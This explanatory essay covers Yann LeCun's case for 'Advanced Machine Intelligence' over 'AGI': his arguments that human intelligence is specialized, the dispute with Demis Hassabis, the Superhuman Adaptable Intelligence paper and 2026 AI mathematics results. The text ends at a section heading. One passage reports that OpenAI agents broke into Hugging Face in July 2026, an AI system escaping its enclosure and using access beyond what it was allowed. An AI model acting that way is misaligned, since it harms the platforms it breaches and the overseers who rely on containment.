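# Yann LeCun's case for "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead of "AGI"

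## What "Advanced Machine Intelligence" means and how LeCun came to use it

Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Yann LeCun's name for the artificial intelligence he wants to build, which would learn how the physical world works, remember, reason and plan. He offers it in place of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the field's usual term for AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly everything human minds can. Definitions of AGI differ, and part of the dispute depends on those differences. Since December 2025, AMI has also been the name of a company, AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded in Paris.

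LeCun is a French computer scientist. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, an image-recognition design that phone cameras and driver-assistance systems still use (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of FAIR, its fundamental AI research lab, and seven as chief AI scientist (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*).

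LeCun argues that people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, but that "general" is the wrong word because evolution fitted human intelligence to a narrow range of problems. He also argues that a large language model (LLM), which learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, will not reach the human level however large it grows. In his view, that requires a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, LeCun said the industry had staked hundreds of billions on LLMs reaching that level, and called the idea "complete BS".

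The two parts are independent. Someone could agree that humans are specialized and still expect LLMs to match them, or keep the term AGI and share all of LeCun's doubts about LLMs. Neither part implies that machines will remain less intelligent than humans. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

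### From "human-level" to "advanced"

LeCun objected to the term "AGI" years before he had a replacement for it. In the 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said he disliked the term because it implies that human intelligence is general, when it is "very, very specialized". The exchange ended with "human-level intelligence" as an acceptable substitute, and LeCun uses that phrase elsewhere in the interview. But human intelligence is also hard to define, as came up in the same exchange.

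The word "autonomous", which LeCun also used in that interview, turned out to matter more. He said the field had intelligent machines but no autonomous ones, meaning machines that work to satisfy an objective instead of doing the one job they learned in training. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out a design for such a machine under a name that already had the initials AMI.

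By October 2024 at the latest, "advanced" had replaced "autonomous". Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports a lecture at Columbia University in which LeCun said of AGI "I hate that term", suggested Advanced Machine Intelligence instead, and noted that Meta had adopted it internally. He still used the older phrase "human-level intelligence" in the lecture's title, which was a question about how machines could reach it.

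LeCun gave the fullest short statement of his position in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which the linguistics blog Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*. "We don't like the term AGI", he says, because human intelligence is "quite specialized", which makes AGI "kind of a misnomer". At Meta they pronounce AMI as a word, "ami", which is French for "friend".

In both talks AMI sounds like a new label for what other people call AGI. A year later LeCun defined it differently. He told Manyika that AMI means the kind of intelligence we observe in animals and humans, and "Not necessarily human-level", because animals are smart too. Human-level AI is a separate, higher standard that requires a system to have all the capabilities of humans and perhaps be better in some domains. For advanced intelligence he said he preferred a third label, "artificial super intelligence" (ASI), because it assumes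 nothing about the nature of human intelligence. On these definitions a machine as intelligent as a cat could count as AMI, though hardly anyone would call it AGI. LeCun does not always keep the terms apart. Later in the same conversation he says the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it gets to "something like AMI or ASI". In February 2026 he also co-wrote a paper proposing another goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI).

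The change from "autonomous" to "advanced" also made the name less informative, because "autonomous" describes something about how a machine works, while "advanced" means only that it is far along. To learn what the newer term requires of a machine, one has to read LeCun's list of requirements.

### What an AMI system has to do

In the Paris talk, LeCun asked for systems that learn world models from sensory input, have consistent memory, plan, reason, and are controllable and safe by design.

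The world model comes first because the planning depends on it. As LeCun defined it to Manyika, a world model takes an idea of the state of the world at time t and an action that someone imagines taking, and predicts the state at time t + 1. A simpler kind leaves out the action and predicts only what will happen next, which is all an astronomer can do with planets. LeCun wants machines to acquire such models largely by watching, as infants do. He says most infants have not worked out at six months that every unsupported object falls, but have by ten months. Eight-month-olds in highchairs throw their toys on the floor again and again, which he regards as an experiment to see whether they fall.

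He was more specific about memory in 2019 than in Paris. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the brain has roughly three kinds of memory: activity in the cortex that fades within about a minute, a store in the hippocampus for things like where a building's exit is, and long-term changes in the connections between neurons. He said a machine that reasons needs something like the hippocampus, plus a network that can consult this store, work on what it finds, and repeat this many times.

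The user specifies a target state, and the system plans by running an optimization procedure to find a sequence of actions that its world model predicts will lead there. This lets the system handle unfamiliar situations if its model is good enough. LeCun adds that plans should possibly be hierarchical, with coarse steps that break down into finer ones. He counts planning as a form of reasoning, so the two items on his list overlap. He objects that a pure LLM produces one word after another without searching for an answer. He concedes that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best, but he considers this "a very primitive form" of search.

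The last requirement, control, needs the most scrutiny. LLM developers instil safe behaviour by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model. LeCun wants that behaviour built into the design from the start. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as explaining that "controllable" systems can be given goals and that, "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

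If it works, that would be a real gain in predictability, but a predictable machine is not necessarily safe. In 2019, discussing HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, LeCun said that a machine with an objective and no constraints will do damaging things to achieve it. He proposed hardwiring some rules, a little like a doctor's oath, and pointed out that lawmakers have been shaping people's objectives for millennia. The safety of a goal-driven machine therefore depends on whoever writes its goals and rules.

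A recent case illustrates the same point. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's view that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay with the leaky enclosures around them. The agents were not AMI systems, and he may well be right about the enclosures. But if his description is accurate, they did harm while pursuing the goals they had.

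The list as a whole also gives no test for whether someone has built the kind of system it describes. Every item is a matter of degree, with no threshold for how much physics the world model must cover, how long the memory must last, or how many steps ahead the system must plan. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta published in June 2025 as a step in this program, scored 77.3 percent on a test of motion understanding, according to the abstract that Language Log reprints, but no score on that test would establish whether a system is AMI.

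LeCun used to be strict about asking for benchmark results. In 2019, Fridman reminded him of his advice to ask anyone who claims to have solved AGI what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet, two standard image-recognition tests. LeCun stood by the principle and said he had been struck by how many people with money to invest fell for claims to have "the algorithm of the cortex". He allowed that a new idea may arrive before there is a benchmark for it, and that building the benchmark is part of the work. AMI still lacks a benchmark, which is reasonable for a research program but makes it an awkward replacement for the term AGI.

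### From Meta to AMI Labs

In 2025, while LeCun was promoting "AMI", his employer, Meta, began to describe its aim as superintelligence. Heise's *Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun* contrasts the company he later founded with that ambition. LeCun can hardly have objected to the word, since he is happy to say "artificial super intelligence", but he disagreed with Meta's route. Meta was turning toward more powerful LLM-based models under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Former employees had told Fortune (2025) that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as commercial teams took priority. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division.

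LeCun confirmed his departure on 18 November 2025. He said he was creating a start-up to continue the AMI research program he had pursued with colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere, so the company took its name from an existing program. By his account in *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he could do it "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", partly because other companies could share the cost. Zuckerberg replied that they could work together. Meta did not invest, but it has talked with LeCun about using AMI's world models in its smart glasses. Smith reports that LeCun put the headquarters in Paris because he considered Silicon Valley "completely hypnotized" by generative models.

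In December 2025 the founders were looking for €500 million, about $586 million. On 10 March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first major investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*. The investors, who include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment. It had twelve employees at about that time.

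LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs and has kept his professorship in New York. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who worked under him at Meta after it bought LeBrun's earlier start-up, Wit.ai. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes this split as deliberate, leaving LeCun free for research. Saining Xie is chief science officer. *AMI Labs*, a page by the investor Serena, lists the company's locations as Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

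On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. This is the Paris list with reasoning and planning merged. In July 2026 the company still had no product and was looking for partners in Asia who could give it practical environments for training, according to *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence* (2026). LeCun had said before leaving Meta that world models might take about a decade to mature, so the lack of a product is not surprising. Its closest thing to a customer is Nabla, a French health-technology company that gets first access to AMI's models and hopes to build medical systems that US regulators can certify. LeBrun founded Nabla and remains its chairman, so the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand.

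LeCun has said that AMI Labs will release its technology as open source. On 29 October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero posted a study that they say shows a small model with well-chosen data forming a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*).

LeBrun avoids both "AGI" and "superintelligence" when he talks about the company's work because, he says, neither term has a useful definition. LeCun instead objects that "AGI" is the wrong name for human-level AI, which depends on the term having a fairly definite meaning. LeBrun's objection also rules out "super intelligence," which LeCun is willing to keep. It is also harder for AMI to escape, because the company is named after a term that covers both animals and people and has no agreed threshold.

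## The argument that human intelligence is specialized

LeCun gives four arguments that human intelligence is specialized, and he tends not to separate them. They concern the wiring of the visual cortex, the number of functions a brain could compute, our inability to notice our own limits, and chess. They prove quite different things, partly because "general" means something different in each.

### The scrambled optic nerve

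On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun offered what he called a "quasi mathematical demonstration" that human intelligence is specialized. About a million nerve fibers leave each eye. Suppose a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibers in a fixed, random way, so that each pixel reaches the wrong place in the brain. LeCun says the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does, even if the operation took place in infancy. Its neurons connect mostly to their neighbors, which suits a world where neighboring points usually belong to the same object. After the shuffle, signals from neighboring points would reach distant neurons that aren't connected to each other.

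LeCun's convolutional networks contain the same assumption about neighboring pixels. Machine-learning researchers call a built-in assumption like this an inductive bias, and it makes a learner better at some problems than at others. A network in which every unit received every pixel would learn shuffled images just as well as ordinary ones, but would usually need more examples to learn either.

Neuroscientists have performed an operation on newborn ferrets that sounds close to LeCun's. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes how researchers redirected fibers from the retina into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the auditory cortex, so that the auditory cortex developed with visual input. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) imaged the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets and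 compared it with the visual cortex of three normal ones. Cells in normal visual cortex respond to lines at a particular angle, and cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, which meet at points called pinwheel centers. The rewired auditory cortex also had these patches and pinwheel centers, and its cells were as selective as those in visual cortex. Its map was cruder, however, with about 1.1 pinwheel centers per square millimeter, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex.

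The ferrets could also use this cortex to see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. When the researchers showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated it as a light. After the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed, they could no longer do this. Even before then, their vision through this route was less sharp than normal vision.

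These results don't refute LeCun, because they don't show that cortex can learn from any input. The experimenters sent the image to a different part of cortex without shuffling its pixels. As Sharma and colleagues note, a map of visual space formed in the rewired cortex, so neighboring points in the image still arrived near each other and local wiring was just as useful. The experiments therefore leave open LeCun's question of whether any part of cortex can handle an image with its pixels out of order.

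Makin and Krakauer doubt that the ferrets show much flexibility. The animals only had to detect a light, which does not require cells tuned to angles, so a generic signal-detecting operation would have been enough. Makin and Krakauer conclude that cortex is never free to take on arbitrary functions, even early in development, which supports LeCun's argument. Their preferred explanation, that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense supplies the input, supports it less because it implies a modest kind of generality.

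Even if LeCun is right about the visual cortex, a person has more than a visual cortex to work with. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in a dispute with François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. Chollet doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain has hardcoded expectations about hands and a moving head. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky allowed that the human motor cortex might be that inflexible but asked why it mattered. He argued that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly airplanes, or train software to do it.

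The same reply can be made to the example of the shuffled optic nerve. Signals from neighboring points tend to rise and fall together, so an engineer with a long enough recording of the fibers could work out which ones had been neighbors and build a device to reverse the shuffling. The visual cortex may well be as specialized as LeCun says, but it does not follow that the engineer's intelligence as a whole is equally specialized.

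### Counting functions

In the same interview, LeCun followed his argument about wiring with a mathematical one. If each nerve fiber is either on or off, recognizing a pattern means answering yes or no for every possible combination of signals. A rule that determines all those answers is called a Boolean function.

With five fibers there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. A function assigns yes or no to each of the 32, so there are 2^32 functions, about 4.3 billion. In general, n fibers allow 2^(2^n) functions. A million fibers allow 2^1,000,000 combinations, a number 301,030 digits long, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. (The podcast's transcript gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, which is really the number of combinations and understates LeCun's case enormously.)

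LeCun had told Fridman that "we are ridiculously specialized", and in December 2025 he gave an upper limit on how many of these functions brains could compute. His estimate assumes 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and 32 bits to describe each one. A complete description of the wiring then takes 3.2×10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different brains of this kind, and together they can compute at most that many functions. This number is negligible compared with 2^(2^1,000,000).

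The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite machine. A machine with B bits of memory has at most 2^B settings. To be capable of every function of a million inputs, it would need 2^1,000,000 bits, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The brain's 3.2×10^15 bits are too few even for 52 inputs, and a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 64.

If "general" means able to compute every function, LeCun is right that humans are not general, but neither is a cat, a data center, a future AMI system or anything else that anyone could build. All of them fall so far short that the differences between them are negligible. People who call something specialized usually mean that it is narrower than something else, and the count of functions can't show that.

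It also gives every function the same weight. Nearly all of them are arbitrary tables of answers that no rule shorter than the table can describe. An animal that cannot recognize such patterns loses nothing unless its survival depends on one.

### Problems that nobody can imagine

Fridman objected that the brain seems impressively adaptable. LeCun replied that we think so because we cannot imagine tasks outside our own comprehension. In the 2024 lecture that Currin reported, he put this more briefly, saying that the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine. This is a tautology, but a useful one, because it means our failure to think of counterexamples is poor evidence that none exist.

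LeCun compares these missing problems to heat. Physicists can describe a box of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, which obey a simple equation, but a complete description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. He says that entropy is what we do not know about the gas, and that we experience it as heat. He adds that the molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that we are "just not wired to perceive".

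This is evidence of a human blind spot only if the molecules' motion contains a pattern that a different mind would find simple. Otherwise, no mind could compress the motion, and our ignorance of it is not a human failing. LeCun gives no example of a pattern that we miss and another mind would catch.

In LeCun and Manyika, he treats simplicity as depending partly on who is judging, and says few things are simple "because of our notion of what is simple". Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science, depends much less on the judge. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. That length varies with the programming language, but the difference between any two languages is limited, so a long sequence that is thoroughly random in one is random in the other too. Most of what we cannot comprehend, in LeCun's sense, would therefore be incomprehensible to any other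 intelligence as well.

### Chess, calculus and cats

LeCun's other examples are more familiar. "Chess. We suck," he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Playing well requires searching a tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory to do so. He told Manyika that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget could not beat us at chess.

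*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, asks whether Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is "actually any good at chess". It answers that he is good for a human but not compared with the best computers, and that writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. The paper also mentions echolocation, which some animals do well and people do not.

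Moravec's paradox complements the chess argument. It holds that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while many tasks people find hard are easy for computers. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which honed the skills we needed to survive and left us clumsy at the rest. LeCun's version is that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do things that any cat can.

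This is good evidence that a task's difficulty depends on the machine doing it, and that human effort is a bad guide to how hard something is computationally. It is weaker evidence that humans are specialized. Carlsen loses to a program that only plays chess, while he can also cook dinner and learn Portuguese. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that even very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. The same reasoning should apply to people who lose at chess. Their losses refute the idea that humans are the best possible performers at everything, but believing in general intelligence doesn't require believing that.

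### The exchange with Hassabis

LeCun said on The Information Bottleneck that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues later defined both terms. Universal intelligence, a concept from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use it, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources.

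Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning, but he argued that the architecture of brains and AI foundation models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealized computer that can carry out any computation. On chess, he found it amazing that humans had invented the game at all, along with everything "from science to 747s", using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right".

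LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained human with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, but said that the important thing is efficiency when resources are limited. The February paper, by contrast, calls the approximate Turing-completeness of human brains "far from an obvious fact". The two statements are compatible because the paper is referring to brains alone, while LeCun's concession assumed unlimited pens and paper.

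LeCun has the stronger argument about Turing machines. Turing-completeness is a low bar, since some very simple devices that nobody considers intelligent meet it if they have unlimited memory. It also concerns what a system can compute once it has the right program, while Hassabis needs a claim about what a system can learn. And it is compatible with the counting argument. Every one of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions is computable, because its answers could in principle be written out in a table, but almost none of those tables would fit in the universe.

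The 747 is a harder example for LeCun to answer. Goldfeder and colleagues credit humans with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize", but only within the range of tasks we evolved to address. Our ancestors never faced aeronautics. If the range includes it anyway, the range is so wide that we learn very little by calling humans specialized, and if not, humans can adapt to tasks outside the range. LeCun could reply that designing an aircraft draws on spatial reasoning and planning, which evolution did favor. That is surely true, but it means that a few evolved abilities let humans do tasks very different from those our ancestors faced, which is roughly what Hassabis means by "general".

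### No Free Lunch

LeCun and Hassabis both accept the No Free Lunch theorem, and LeCun relies on it heavily. He told Manyika that there can "never be a completely general intelligence" because, according to the theorem, any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

David Wolpert proved the best-known version for learning in 1996. If all possible yes-or-no problems count equally, every learner averages 50 percent on examples it has not seen. In the case of the five fibers, suppose a learner has the correct answers for 31 of the 32 combinations and has to guess the last one. Exactly two functions fit the 31 answers, and they give opposite answers for the last combination. Any guess is right for one function and wrong for the other, so a careful method does no better than a foolish one.

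This result depends on counting all problems equally, but problems do not occur equally often in the world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using the measure of complexity described above. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of a given length have a description even ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, so an equal average over all problems is almost entirely an average over noise, from which nothing can learn. By contrast, when the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, they could reject with extremely high confidence the idea that the labels were random.

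One of Goldblum and colleagues' experiments also bears on LeCun's optic nerve example. They took tables of data, such as airline delays, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and fed them to convolutional networks. Neighboring "pixels" had no spatial relation to each other, much like the signals LeCun's patient would receive. The networks learned anyway, and the team proved guarantees that accounted for most of their performance. Goldblum and colleagues credit a general preference for simple rules, which the networks have in addition to their local wiring. The result doesn't contradict LeCun, who said only that shuffled vision would be worse than normal vision, but it does show that a learner with a strong bias toward one kind of problem can still do useful work on a very different kind.

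Chollet had used the theorem in 2017 much as LeCun does now, citing it as proof that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human", just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied with an example about coin flips. A predictor that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and useless for learning about any other. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, instead gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so after four heads in a row the probability is 5/6. This rule gets close to whatever bias the coin has within a couple of hundred flips, and it loses little if the coin is fair. But it cannot detect the repeating pattern in HTTHTTHTT, which a person would notice.

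So predictors differ in how much of a patterned world they can handle, even though they all score the same under the theorem. Someone who regarded every sequence of coin flips as equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still give the next flip even odds. Yudkowsky argues that humans are more general than octopuses in this sense, which is why we can walk on the Moon, where learning from experience works as it does on Earth. He concedes that we would stop functioning in a universe where the past was no guide to the future.

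None of this proves that broad competence is easy to achieve. A forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, dismisses the No Free Lunch theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments, only in most of them. It then asks whether generalizing might be very hard anyway, for reasons the theorems do not capture. LeCun's position would survive as the claim that generalizing is very hard, which experiments could settle. The record of machine learning so far does not favor that claim. Goldblum and colleagues point out that researchers once built separate, hand-designed systems for images and for language, then replaced them with a few kinds of neural network, and now use one design, the transformer, for nearly all of that work.

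## Whether AGI should be replaced as the goal of AI research

In a February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that the field should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. They think it would be a mistake to keep the term "AGI" if human intelligence is specialized. Researchers could still keep it, much as physicists kept the word "atom", which means "uncuttable", after learning that atoms can be split.

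Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people use "AGI" loosely. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved, after the interviewer defined it as AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) also describes a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI that reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the more serious definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count.

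### Three tests for a definition

According to the paper, a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. It is feasible if nothing in theory rules out the goal it describes. It is consistent if anything it calls general really is general. It is assessable if it provides a clear measure of progress and suggests what to work on next.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence fails the feasibility test because it covers every computable environment. They object that an agent with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many.

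That objection treats all tasks as equally important, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments. An environment whose shortest description is K bits long gets a weight of 2^−K, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. A finite agent can therefore earn a respectable score in the simpler environments. The formula is weaker on assessability, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Hutter acknowledged practical obstacles to turning the formula into a test.

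François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this inconsistent because Chollet admits that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Goldfeder and colleagues consider this inconsistent too, since the adult is not general, and also too narrow, because AI could do useful things that no adult can.

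OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The paper calls this definition impossible to assess because the list of jobs to test would keep growing. Its table of verdicts lists the same definition again, credited to researchers at Google DeepMind, and there faults it for inconsistency, though the paper notes that a definition can fail in several ways.

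The verdicts on consistency depend almost entirely on the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their goal "educated-adult-level AI", the charge of inconsistency would disappear and only the complaint about narrowness would remain. It is also quite possible to assess systems against their definition. Kahn reports that they scored GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 57 percent.

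"General" also had a modest meaning when the term caught on. In the early 2000s, Ben Goertzel wanted a title for a book about systems that, unlike the programs of the day, could do more than one task, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence." Humans are clearly general in that sense. Goertzel's definition even required a system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built, which is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues want.

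They expect the objection that this is all semantics, and answer that semantics are extremely important when defining the goal of an entire field. They argue that the belief that humans are general obscures how anyone could build such an intelligence and encourages researchers to settle for imitating people. The worry about imitation is reasonable, but their favorite example, AlphaFold, counts against it. Legg put AGI on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010, and that goal did not stop the company from building a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which nobody can do in their head.

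### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The paper defines an SAI as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. Its measure is how quickly it learns new tasks. A system that had never seen a tax return would qualify if it could quickly learn to prepare one better than any accountant, and could do the same for every other human task.

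Goldfeder and colleagues consider this feasible because the system does not have to be good at everything at once, which is an advantage over a definition that requires every skill in advance. But the range of tasks is still enormous, and a system that can learn to outdo people at plumbing, diplomacy and topology needs some very widely useful abilities before it starts. Those abilities are roughly what Hassabis means by general intelligence. Outdoing people at literally "any task" is also impossible, because a person who plays tic-tac-toe correctly never loses. The abstract's narrower standard, "anything important that we can do", is more sensible but requires someone to decide what is important.

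The same problem arises for tasks outside the human range. The authors require these to have "utility", to exclude infinitely many useless ones, but they don't define the word. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and call the choice largely orthogonal to their argument. But the choice does affect the argument, because the feasibility of SAI depends on how many tasks count as useful. If utility means economic value, their objection to OpenAI that the list of jobs keeps growing also applies to SAI.

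Measuring learning speed requires choosing tasks, just as writing a list of skills does. Suppose one system learns a new board game in an hour and welding in a year, while another needs a month for each. Which one adapts faster depends on how much weight the tester gives each task. The tester must also decide what counts as having learned a task and allow for what the system knew beforehand. A model trained on ten thousand chess books will seem to learn chess very quickly. Chollet's definition corrects for prior knowledge and experience, but the metric in the SAI paper does not.

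LeCun and his co-authors say that testing skills one at a time would never end, so researchers should aim to minimize the time a system takes to adapt instead. In practice, researchers would have to measure adaptation time on a sample of tasks. Chollet and colleagues did this with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, which puts AI agents in unfamiliar interactive environments where they have to work out the goal as they go. ARC-AGI-3 shows that learning efficiency can be measured on a chosen set of tasks. But OpenAI, and anyone else who defines AGI by what a system can do, could also test systems on a sample of tasks.

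SAI passes the consistency test mainly by leaving out the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is most similar to Chollet's, but they object to the word "general" and reject his view that researchers should benchmark progress against human intelligence. They think doing so would limit AI to human tasks and human methods. However, showing that a system exceeds humans still requires comparing it with some humans.

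### Proteins and laundry

The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. The case for this is partly economic, because computing power and network capacity spent on laundry are unavailable for proteins. The paper points out that evolution and markets, which also work with limited resources, often favor specialists.

Training a network on one task can also make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. A network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and if two tasks share those connections, an adjustment that improves performance on one may worsen it on the other. The paper concedes that tasks with a common structure can help each other, so the argument depends on which tasks a developer combines.

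The paper's main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which its makers designed and trained for a single scientific problem. The paper also cites models that route each input to a few specialized parts of the network, and treats this design as an admission that no network should use all its parts for everything.

The routing example supports the paper's case less well than AlphaFold does, because developers train a model with routing as one system and people use it as one. The paper makes an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization". A single machine with a protein part and a laundry part would meet that exception, so the slogan rules out very little.

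The year's mathematical results are a better test, because the leading systems had not been built for the problems they solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither specially trained for mathematics nor aimed at this problem.

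The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* questions how much outsiders can know about a model's specialization, since a company can fine-tune an "internal model" without changing its name. But the article relays a report that the mathematician Xiao Ma had shown that ChatGPT 5.5 could find the result. That would mean heavy specialization wasn't necessary, although a problem is easier once somebody knows which answer to look for.

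In August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open mathematics problems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI called Astra its "next major model" and estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for another model, Sol. Astra was therefore not a dedicated mathematics program, though the internal version may have differed from the one customers received.

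In September another OpenAI effort solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents needed about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Because a large team of agents was working on a few famous problems, the result is weaker evidence about what a single general model can do.

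The October manuscripts are stronger evidence. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof produced them, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share solved in full at 63 percent in *On mass-produced math*, with another 27 percent solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

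OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the system only as an "internal frontier model" that the company is working to release, so the share of its training devoted to mathematics is unknown. It was clearly not specialized in the way AlphaFold is. One model worked on thousands of problems, and each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

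This refutes the idea that a broad system cannot also excel at difficult, narrow tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues claim, more carefully, that a generalist will probably not beat a specialist given the same limited resources. To test this, someone would have to train a generalist and a system that learns only mathematics on equal budgets. The specialist might still lose, because mathematicians also read papers and write code, and a model can learn those skills from other material.

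None of these models had to do physical tasks, such as folding a towel, either. Topology and number theory have more in common with each other than with folding laundry, so interference may still be a serious problem for a system that must both prove theorems and control a robot. The paper says that specializing in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, and it does not advise training every specialist from scratch. It recommends that systems acquire this knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself. Developers already train general models in much this way.

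### Researchers who keep the word

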